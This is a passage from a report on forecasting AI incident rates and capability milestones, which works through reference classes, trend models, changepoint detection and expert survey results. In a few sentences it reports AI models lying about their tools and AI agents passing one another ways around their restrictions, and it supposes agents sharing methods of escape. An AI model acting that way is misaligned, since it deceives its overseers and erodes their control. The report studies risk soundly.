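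The choice of class makes an even bigger difference for advanced AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes that could serve as a starting point for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The averages below are for a period of 50 years:

| Class | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that went extinct | 6.7% |
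| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

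The figure for earlier inventions mostly reflects an assumption, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts with a belief equivalent to having seen half an extinction in one invention. After ten harmless inventions, this gives a 0.5/11, or 4.5%, chance that the next one causes extinction. Starting with one extinction in two inventions would give 1/12, or 8.3%, from the same record.

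Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a reference class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that comparing them shows which assumptions a high or low estimate depends on. In this case, forecasters become more worried about AI the more weight they give to what humans have done to other animals.

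## Projecting a rate that keeps changing

A base rate from past events applies to next year only if nothing important has changed. Statisticians call a process nonstationary if the rate of events or the distribution of their sizes changes over time. AI incidents are almost certainly nonstationary, because AI systems, their uses and their safeguards can all change within months.

Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 100 people now occur at a rate of 0.05 per year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in five years is 22%. If it grows continuously by 50% a year, the expected number of incidents is the area under the rising curve:

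0.05 × (1.5⁵ − 1) / ln(1.5) = 0.81

The chance of at least one is then 1 − exp(−0.81), or 56%. The last two years contribute almost two-thirds of the expected incidents:

| Year | Expected incidents, constant rate | Expected incidents, growing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The timing of growth within each year also matters. If the rate stays at 0.05 incidents per year for the first year and then rises by half at the start of each later year, the chance of at least one incident in five years is 48%.

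### From return period to design life level

A return period is hard to interpret when the rate changes. In the growing case, the return period (one divided by the rate) falls from 20 years at the start to 2.6 years at the end. The average wait for the first incident is 4.6 years if the rate keeps growing forever, 5.0 years if it levels off after year five, and 12.8 years if it drops back to 0.05 after year five. The chance of an incident in the first five years is 56% in all three cases.

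Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose that engineers state the risk over a specific span of years. Engineers choose an acceptable risk, and the design life level is the size that the largest event in the span has that chance of exceeding. In the paper's example, the typical yearly high water at an imaginary dike, and the variation around it, grow each year by 0.2% of their 2015 values. For 2015–2064 and a risk of 5%, the design life level is 11.5 meters. An engineer who assumed that 2015 conditions would last would build to 10.9 meters, which leaves a risk of about 6.5%. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 meters is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it ends in 2064, but the risk during 2015–2064 is 5% in both cases.

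Other researchers had redefined the 100-year level as the level that would be exceeded once, on average, over the next 100 years. Rootzén and Katz point out that this makes the chance of at least one exceedance about 63%, which is far too high if an exceedance means a catastrophe.

The same calculation works for AI losses. The earlier invented case had four losses a year above $10 million and a tail shape of 0.5. If the rate is constant, the largest loss of the next five years has a 5% chance of exceeding $385 million. If the rate grows by 50% a year and the distribution of sizes stays the same, the loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded rises to about $700 million.

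A design life level can still be very uncertain. Rootzén and Katz used 75 years of rainfall records from Manjimup in Western Australia, where the heaviest winter rains have been getting lighter. They estimated that the heaviest daily winter rainfall of 2011–2060 has a 5% chance of exceeding 121 millimeters. The standard error was 36 millimeters, so a 95% range would run from about 50 to 190 millimeters. That range assumes the downward trend is a straight line and will continue.

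### The dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists have argued for years over whether to put such trends into their models. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) described stationarity as the idea that natural systems vary within an "unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable for dams and other waterworks, on which the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year. British flood engineers routinely made the same assumption for every variable except mean sea level, according to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*.

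Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that a correct trend reduces bias, meaning systematic error, but every extra parameter makes the estimate noisier. If the trend comes from an unreliable projection, both bias and noise can increase. They accept a nonstationary model when something known and predictable drives the change, such as urban growth around a river. When people know that conditions will change but not how, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis recommend a stationary model with a wider spread.

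An invented record of 20 incidents in five years illustrates the cost. The aim is to estimate the rate in the third year after the record ends. One forecaster uses the average of the five years, and another fits a constant percentage growth per year. Their typical errors are roughly:

| True growth per year | Error using the average | Error using a fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 2.3 |
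| 17% | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 50% | Factor of 6.6 | Factor of 2.2 |

Fitting a trend makes the projection more accurate when the true growth is larger than the standard error of the estimated growth, which is about 17% a year here. That threshold would be about 65% a year with only two incidents in five years, and about 2% with 1,000. A trend is therefore easy to justify for recorded AI incidents as a whole but hard to justify for serious ones, such as those with at least 100 deaths, unless there is evidence for it besides the count.

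Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reached a similar conclusion by adding confidence intervals to published analyses of three American rivers. When forecasters choose the form of a trend only because it fits the data, that choice adds error, and the resulting model may be no more accurate than a stationary one. Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend keeping the stationary model in such cases and reporting its uncertainty honestly. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that local trends in long climate records often reverse, and that projections can make uncertainty appear smaller than it is.

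Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agreed in their reply, *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, that extra parameters add noise, but they worried more about missing a real trend because the record is too noisy to show it. In the invented record above, true growth of 20% a year would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant trend. Milly and colleagues wanted to combine river records with climate theory, models and expert opinion, and had never proposed to find the effects of climate change from the records alone. They argued that an uncertain projection can still be useful if the calculation includes its uncertainty.

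The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want data and a physical reason for any trend, and they disagree partly about what "stationarity" means. Milly and colleagues observe that advice to allow for more uncertainty in the future implies that the distribution changes over time and is therefore nonstationary.

For AI, the case for including growth in use is strong, and much stronger than the case for extrapolating a curve through a few serious incidents. Companies can measure use, and there is an obvious reason for it to affect the number of incidents.

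### Extending a trend in time

The simplest model of change makes the rate depend only on the date. In November 2025, a team of forecasters applied one to the AI Incident Database. It was a Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a Poisson variable and fits the logarithm of its expected value. Leaving out some refinements, the model is:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021, or 0 before then)

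In the first model, incident counts grow by a factor of exp(b) each year before 2021 and exp(b + c) each year afterward. The team chose 2021 because counts began to rise faster around then. They also gave recent years more weight and let the curve bend slightly. A second model divided the total among types of incident, giving extra weight to types whose share had recently surged. Simulations then produced a range for each number.

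| | Recorded in 2024 | Median for 2025 | Median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 215 | 302 | 1,902 |
| Malicious use | 83 | 76 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 |
| AI system failures | 40 | 42 | 206 |

The medians for all incidents grow by about 44% a year. The 90% range for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500, which is 4 to 8 times the team's median for 2025. The team described it as a 6- to 11-fold increase over 2025, but they compared it with 215, the count for 2024. The 2025 median was too low, since the database now lists 362 incidents for that year, but the shape of the curve affects the 2030 forecast more than this error does.

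Rootzén and Katz warn that different trends can fit the past almost equally well and then diverge. For example, the incident totals were 149 in 2023, 215 in 2024 and, by the team's median, 302 in 2025, so the yearly increase rose from 66 to 87. If the increase keeps growing by 21 each year, the curve passes exactly through all three totals and reaches 1,052 in 2030, well below the bottom of the 90% range. The range allows for errors within the chosen family of curves but not for choosing the wrong family.

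The team acknowledged that they were forecasting recorded incidents, not all harm, and that their model doesn't include a levelling off in AI adoption. They also noted that one person had compiled half of the reports in the database. If that person stopped, the recorded rate could fall sharply even if incidents were just as frequent.

### Explaining the rate with use, autonomy and capability

A second kind of model replaces the date with the things that might drive the rate:

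ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + b × autonomy + c × capability

If exposure doubles and nothing else changes, expected incidents double. The coefficients b and c measure how much expected incidents per unit of exposure rise or fall as AI systems act more independently or become more capable. Forecasting of this general kind is well established in other safety-critical fields, but Sidhu and colleagues found that work on AI incidents has mostly looked for causes and general patterns.

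Abraham and colleagues fitted a partial example to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure with their index of GitHub stars, and the other variables were time, time squared and Google searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Including searches may correct for media attention, or it may mostly add noise, which is the same problem hydrologists face.

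To forecast with such a model, forecasters need future values of its variables. Suppose they measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and the rate of incidents with at least 100 deaths rises by 40% each time that length doubles. Suppose also that the rate is now 0.05 per year and exposure stays the same.

| Growth in task length | Chance of an incident in one year | Chance of an incident in three years |
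|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6% | 23% |
| Doubles every 6 months | 7% | 38% |

The model gives no basis for choosing between these rows. A forecaster who considers them equally likely gets 25% over three years, a figure that depends as much on a capability forecast as on incident data. The choice makes little difference over one year.

If a capability affects the incident rate only once it passes a threshold, projecting the rate requires a milestone forecast. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 incidents per year when capability X arrives. The chance of an incident within five years is 80% if X arrives after two years, 50% if it arrives after four and 22% if it does not arrive in that time. If these three cases have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, the overall chance is 44%.

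So forecasting a rate over several years does not always avoid the difficulty of predicting milestones, but it may reduce the effect of errors. In the task-length example, a forecast that overestimated future task length by a factor of eight (three doublings) would overestimate the rate by a factor of only 2.7.

The coefficients are also hard to estimate because use, autonomy and capability have all been rising together. If use and capability both doubled every year and incidents quadrupled, the record would fit a model in which each use of a more capable system is more dangerous. It would fit equally well if capability made no difference and incidents grew with the square of use, for example because agents share methods of escape. The two explanations would give very different forecasts for a highly capable model with few users. Comparing systems of different capability in the same year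 would help show which explanation is right.

### Abrupt shifts and incident phases

AI incident rates can also jump, because a company can replace the model behind a product for all its users at once. For example, OpenAI's measured rate of lying about tools more than tripled when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. Extrapolating a smooth trend from the earlier months would have missed this increase.

Changepoint detection looks for such jumps by dividing a series into segments, each with its own average. Suppose eight monthly counts are 1, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7, 6 and 7. With a single average of 4, the squared distances from the average add up to 52. With a break after the fourth month, the averages are 1.5 and 6.5, and the total is only 2. An extra break never worsens the best fit, so the method adds a penalty for each one. Here the break lowers the total by 50, so the method keeps it if the penalty is below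 50.

Abraham and colleagues combine this method with their six phases, which they adapted from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to choose policies before they had reliable case counts, so they classified outbreaks by phase.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents observed, which may reflect poor detection |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
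| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents rise faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a persistently high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and with less severity |
| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and mild |

Knowing which phase incidents are in can guide policy even when the exact rate is unknown. Rare incidents might call only for monitoring, while a rapid rise in incidents might justify an investigation. But the boundaries between phases are partly arbitrary. For driverless cars, moving one threshold to 0.5 standard deviations above the average cut the share of months classed as "endemic and unmitigated" from 30% to 10%.

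For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues looked for breaks in a score that compares recorded incidents with the number their regression expects:

score = ln(recorded incidents / expected incidents)

In the main analysis, the score moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. Recorded incidents averaged 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022 and 6.5 a month afterward. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake incidents went from dormant to endemic without an outbreak in between, and that the change is irreversible.

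The evidence for a lasting increase in recorded incidents is good, but its date is much less certain. The main break fell in February 2022 under other settings for how quickly old GitHub stars lose their weight, and in September 2021 when the analysis was repeated with the original setting. A lower penalty produced more segments and moved the start of the endemic phase to January 2023, when the recorded count itself jumped from an average of 0.7 a month to 6.7. The March 2022 date is therefore not much use for forecasting counts.

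The regression already includes time, so the score measures whether incidents are above or below a fitted curve, not how often they occur. Recorded incidents reached their highest average, 13.2 a month, from February to September 2025, but the score stayed close to its long-run average because the exposure index had grown too. The six-phase rules classify the whole period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues call it "unmitigated" because no outside intervention has been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

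Knowing that a break has happened does not settle what comes next. Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to forecast deepfake incidents 12 months ahead:

| What the method assumes | Incidents per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The peak has passed and counts return toward their average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| Counts stabilize at a high level | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| The trend of 2023–2025 continues | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

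The highest and lowest ranges do not overlap. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3, hides a disagreement that the data could not resolve.

A phase model can also produce a rate, given the chance of moving between phases and a rate for each. Abraham and colleagues give a hypothetical type of incident in the "rare" phase with a 65% chance of staying there and a 30% chance of moving to "rapid expansion". Suppose the rates in these phases are 0.05 and 0.5 per year, and the remaining 5% goes to later phases with a rate of 1. The expected rate for the next period is:

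0.65 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23 per year

Almost all of this comes from phases that the incident type has not yet reached, so the chances of moving between phases matter more than the current rate, but they are very hard to estimate. Deepfakes spent 60 months in the dormant phase and left it once. If the chance of leaving was the same every month, the 95% range for the average time before leaving runs from 16 months to almost 200 years.

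### Copied failures and safety responses

One incident can make another more likely. Criminals can copy a successful scam, and an AI agent can pass on a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Open software is especially easy to copy. Programmers copied deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub, and Abraham and colleagues point out that no regulator can recall those copies.

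A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, is a standard way to model this. New causes produce incidents at a background rate, and each incident triggers some further incidents on average:

total rate = background rate / (1 − average number triggered by each incident)

If the background rate is 0.025 incidents per year and each incident directly triggers 0.5 more on average, the total rate is 0.05 per year. But immediately after an incident, there is a 39% chance that it will trigger at least one more. The total rate is also very sensitive to the average number of incidents each one triggers. Raising that average from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total rate, from 0.125 to 0.25 per year. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, because each incident triggers at least one more on average and the rate never settles at a constant level.

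Abraham and colleagues considered a Hawkes process but had too few incidents to fit one reliably. A simpler check for clustering compares the variance of the counts with their average, which are equal in a Poisson process. For driverless cars, the variance was only 1.2 times the average. For deepfakes, the equivalent ratio was 1.85 after accounting for exposure, time and searches. Extra press attention after a famous case can produce the same clustering as copying. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some entries in the AI Incident Database combine several incidents, which can hide clusters. British flood researchers face a related problem with records of yearly maxima, and *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding* calls for more attention to how floods cluster.

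Safety responses work in the opposite direction. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days. Suppose AI incidents with at least 100 deaths occur at a rate of 0.05 per year, and the first one leads to rules that permanently halve that rate. The chance of at least one such incident in 30 years would still be 78%, but the expected number would fall from 1.5 to 1.1.

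Abraham and colleagues describe driverless-car incidents as following a cycle of crisis and recovery, but their statistics give this little support. They tested 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and none had a statistically significant effect on recorded incidents. A plain Poisson model also fits the monthly counts about as well as a more complex one, so chance could explain much of the apparent cycle.

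They report stronger effects for deepfakes. Their risk score rose sharply after Facebook launched a deepfake detection contest in December 2019 and fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But each test compared the three months before an event with the three months after it. The database had only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the average three-month period contained less than one. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of either event.

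### How long old data remain useful

Older incidents reduce the noise in an estimate but describe a more outdated rate. For a forecaster who uses a simple average of recent months to predict next year, the squared error on a logarithmic scale is roughly:

1 / (incidents in the period) + (yearly growth × years from the middle of the period to the middle of next year)²

Growth here means the change per year in the logarithm of the rate, or about 0.41 for 50% growth. The best number of months to include depends on how common the incidents are and how fast their rate changes:

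| Incidents per year | Rate grows 10% a year | Rate grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 42 months | 14 months |
| 0.4 | 95 months | 34 months |

For rare incidents, using older data is better even though conditions have changed, because a recent period would contain almost no incidents. Even then, with 0.4 incidents a year and 50% growth, the best period contains about one incident on average, and the estimate is typically off by more than a factor of three.

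Forecasters can also reduce the weight of old data gradually. In the Bayesian method described earlier, a belief with the weight of one incident in 20 years has a = 1 and b = 20. Halving both numbers each year keeps the estimate at 0.05 per year but lets new data change it more. If an incident then occurs in the next year, the estimate rises to 1.5/11, or 0.14 per year. Without the halving, it would rise to 2/21, or 0.10.

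Another approach is to correct the old data before using them. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, recommend adapting past observations to represent future conditions and then treating them as stationary. Suppose AI agents caused 10 incidents last year in 2 million hours of running time, and companies expect 10 million hours next year. A new permission check would have prevented 6 of the 10. The adjusted forecast is:

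(10 − 6) × 10 / 2 = 20 incidents

This method keeps all the old data and makes each assumption visible, but it leaves out failures that only the new systems can produce. The forecaster has to estimate those separately, from tests or scenarios.

Data on some parts of a rate also goes out of date faster than data on others. How often a particular model produces deceptive statements about its tools may be irrelevant once the company replaces that model. How often doctors follow a wrong recommendation, or how many criminals attempt fraud, probably changes more slowly. A forecaster who estimates these parts separately can use years of data for the slow ones and only the latest model's record for the fast ones.

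## How well incident rates and milestone dates have been forecast

One-year-ahead forecasts of how many AI incidents a public database will record have missed by about 5% to 25%. Forecasts of when AI would gain a particular ability have often missed by years. But the incident forecasts covered common events over a short period, and forecasts of serious incidents, such as those that kill at least 100 people, have almost no track record.

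### Testing an incident forecast on past years

The forecasters who projected 1,902 recorded incidents for 2030 backtested their model by using earlier data to predict past years. They compared it with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth. The baseline's 2022 figure below is calculated from its average error over the three test years.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Baseline | Baseline's error |
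|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7% | 95 or 101 | 3% |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 19% | 128 | 14% |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 5% | 160 | 26% |

The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 14.3% for the baseline. The model was closer only in 2024, when incidents surged, and the baseline was closer in the other two years. All three of the model's forecasts were too low.

A backtest is also easier than a real forecast. The team had already seen growth speed up after 2021 when they built that change into the model. They tested their 90% ranges on the same three years they used to set the width of those ranges. With a narrower setting, 2023 fell outside its range, so they chose a wider one that covered all three years. Three successes would be weak evidence anyway, because if outcomes are independent, ranges that are right only 70% of the time will cover three in a row about a third of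 the time.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the team published a median forecast of 302 incidents for that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362, so the forecast was 17% too low. Much of the outcome was already known when the forecast came out. Booth reported that the database had more incidents for the first ten months of 2025 than for all of 2024.

Both figures come from the AI Incident Database and count incidents rather than news reports, but the two series don't fully match. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. The team also has 149 for 2023 but only 215 for 2024, possibly because they used incidents that MIT had classified. Scaling their 2025 forecast up by 233/215 gives 327, which is 10% too low.

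Late additions also keep raising the count for 2025. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists at least 37 more incidents from that year. Adding them to Stanford's figure brings the total to about 400, which makes the original forecast 24% too low and the scaled one 18% too low.

A forecaster could have done better without a model by assuming that Stanford's 56.4% growth would repeat for another year. That gives 364 incidents for 2025, almost exactly the figure Stanford later published. The match was partly luck, but the model has not yet been shown to beat simple rules.

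The team's median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. The first incident dated 2026 is number 1328 in the AI Incident Database, and by mid-November the front page showed number 1828. The editors had therefore added about 500 incidents, but many of these happened in earlier years. Of the first 122 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July, only 72 are about events in 2026. If that share is typical, the database had about 300 incidents for 2026 by mid-November. The final figure will depend on the rest of the year and on late additions, so nobody can score this forecast before 2027. The simple rule of repeating 2025's growth would give about 560 incidents, so the outcome should help show whether the rule or the model is better.

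These tests all use recorded totals, and a forecast could be right about those totals but wrong about how many companies have incidents. The database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but in a survey of businesses by McKinsey and the AI Index, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both years. Among the organizations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

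Scoring a forecast of severe incidents would be harder still, because people disagree about which incidents are severe. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

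Several language models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but that is a low standard. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could change how many past incidents are rated severe. Forecasting incidents with at least ten deaths would avoid most of this problem, although someone would still have to decide whether AI caused the deaths.

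### Capabilities that came early and late

Milestone forecasts have a longer record than incident-rate forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 about when AI would be able to do various tasks, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table compares some of these forecasts, and one by Tesla's chief executive, with what happened.

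| Milestone | Forecast made in | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Writing a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Not reached by then |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | Reached in July 2025 |

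In these examples, AI reached milestones in writing and mathematics earlier than forecast and those in physical tasks later. Driverless cars have continued to lag behind forecasts. Six years after Tesla's target date, Waymo's figures for driving without a human covered only five American metropolitan areas.

A milestone forecast can be reasonable even if its median turns out wrong by several years. The low probabilities given to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 are stronger evidence against the forecasters. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. One such surprise could be bad luck, but forecasters are overconfident if events they give a 2% chance happen regularly.

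In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests why superforecasters might do worse on long-range questions. People who practice on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than they expect. Expecting slow change improves their scores over a few months but could mislead them over a decade. They also get little chance to correct this, since a ten-year question takes ten years to resolve.

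Experts have also revised their dates sharply. In a 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave unaided machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reported that a survey one year later put the date at 2047. When the researchers asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

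Public forecasts moved in the same direction. By early 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave roughly even odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive before 2030. The odds depended on the definition. Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI in use, so forecasters who expect the same future can give different dates.

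More recent revisions have moved dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over most AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at the time and around 2030 by the end of 2025. In 2026, the group moved its dates back toward the present. The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years away would take about three.

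AI's hacking ability has improved faster than the trend. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

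Research on long-range forecasting outside AI gives mixed results. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose early studies found that the accuracy of experts on politics and economics fell toward chance about five years out. But in a 2023 paper, experts who had forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A score of 0.07 alone does not show that the experts could tell which events would happen, because if only 7.6% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 7.6% every time would get the same score.

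The forecasts' different time spans explain some of the gap in accuracy between incident counts and milestone dates, but probably not all of it. In August 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be about 13% the following June, but it was 50%. A single research advance can sharply raise a benchmark score within months, whereas a yearly incident count adds up hundreds of mostly separate events, so a few surprises do not change the total much. It is unknown whether this stability extends to longer forecasts. The AI Incident Database opened only in 2020, so nobody has yet been able to score a ten-year forecast of its contents.

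### Why rare rates are hard to score

The stability of large counts doesn't help in forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster believes that AI incidents with at least 100 deaths occur once in 20 years on average, and another believes once in 10. Ten years then pass without one. The first forecaster's rate gave this a 61% chance, or exp(−0.5), and the second's gave it 37%, or exp(−1). The evidence favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.65. It would take 60 years without an incident to reach a factor of 20.

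Actual incidents also provide evidence, but it still takes a very long time to tell which forecaster is right. The evidence for the correct forecaster, averaged on a logarithmic scale, reaches a factor of 20 after about 155 years if the true rate is 1 in 10 a year, and after about 195 years if it is 1 in 20. If the forecasters disagreed in the same proportion about a common event, with one predicting 50 a year and the other 100, it would take about two months.

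Scoring rules can reward the wrong people in the meantime. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. Until one happens, forecasters who answer close to 0% have a better record than those who correctly answer 2%. With the Brier score, the penalties are:

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Each year without a catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0 |
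| A year with a catastrophe | 0.96 | 1 |
| Total if the first catastrophe comes in year 50 | 0.98 | 1 |

There is a 67% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years, so forecasters who ignored the risk would probably score better in a 20-year contest. A catastrophe would reverse the ranking, but the difference in total score is so small that errors on a few other questions could easily outweigh it. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who answered 0% if the event occurs. But it also favors that forecaster as long as the event does not occur.

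Forecasters can get evidence faster by pooling many rare events. If the two forecasters disagreed by a factor of two on the rate of each of 40 types of incident, and each type truly occurred once every 10 years on average, the 155-year wait would fall to about four years. This would test their judgment across the whole set, not their estimate for any one type. It also assumes that the types are independent, which may not hold if one faulty model update causes several types of incident at once.

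A high incident forecast can also look wrong because it persuaded companies to fix the danger and so prevented the incident. Sempere notes that forecasters could estimate the probability if nobody acts, but nobody could check that estimate once someone had acted. Milestone forecasts can also affect their outcomes, for example by attracting investment, but people rarely try to stop a capability from arriving.

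Forecasts can be checked for consistency even before outcomes are known. In early 2025, Manifold users put the chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 at 55%, and the chance that one would kill at least 10,000 at 56%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders, so the error may be due more to low interest in the questions than to poor forecasting skill.

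### Current expectations of harm

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The most commonly expected causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

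Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of 0.25 × 62%, or about 16%, by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Applying −ln(1 − P) to these figures and dividing the increase in each period by its length gives a yearly rate:

| Period | Chance of at least one event by the end | Implied rate per year |
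|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 16% | 0.03 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 0.05 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 0.04 |

The median expert's forecast corresponds to roughly 3% to 5% a year, or a return period of 20 to 33 years. This approximation treats the rate as constant within each period, takes "by 2031" to mean the end of that year, and multiplies two medians, whose product may not match any single expert's forecast. The differences between the three periods are too small to show that the experts expect the danger to peak in the early 2030s.

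In early 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which implies a rate of about 0.23 per year. This is much higher than LEAP's forecast, and Metaculus's lower damage threshold could explain much of the difference. But the Metaculus question excluded misuse and harm caused by human negligence, which should make its event rarer. Neither group has a record of such events to check its estimate against.

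An event above LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths may already have happened. According to press reports, the US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 killed about 120 children and involved an AI targeting system. Whether AI caused the deaths is disputed. If it did, and if LEAP's question covered such cases, an event with an estimated rate of 3% to 5% a year had occurred shortly before the survey.

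The wording of a milestone question can matter just as much. LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would have counted if the question had not been limited to initial releases.

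LEAP's results also show how far expectations of harm depend on expectations of progress. The panel considered a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For each scenario, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their median answers were:

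| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

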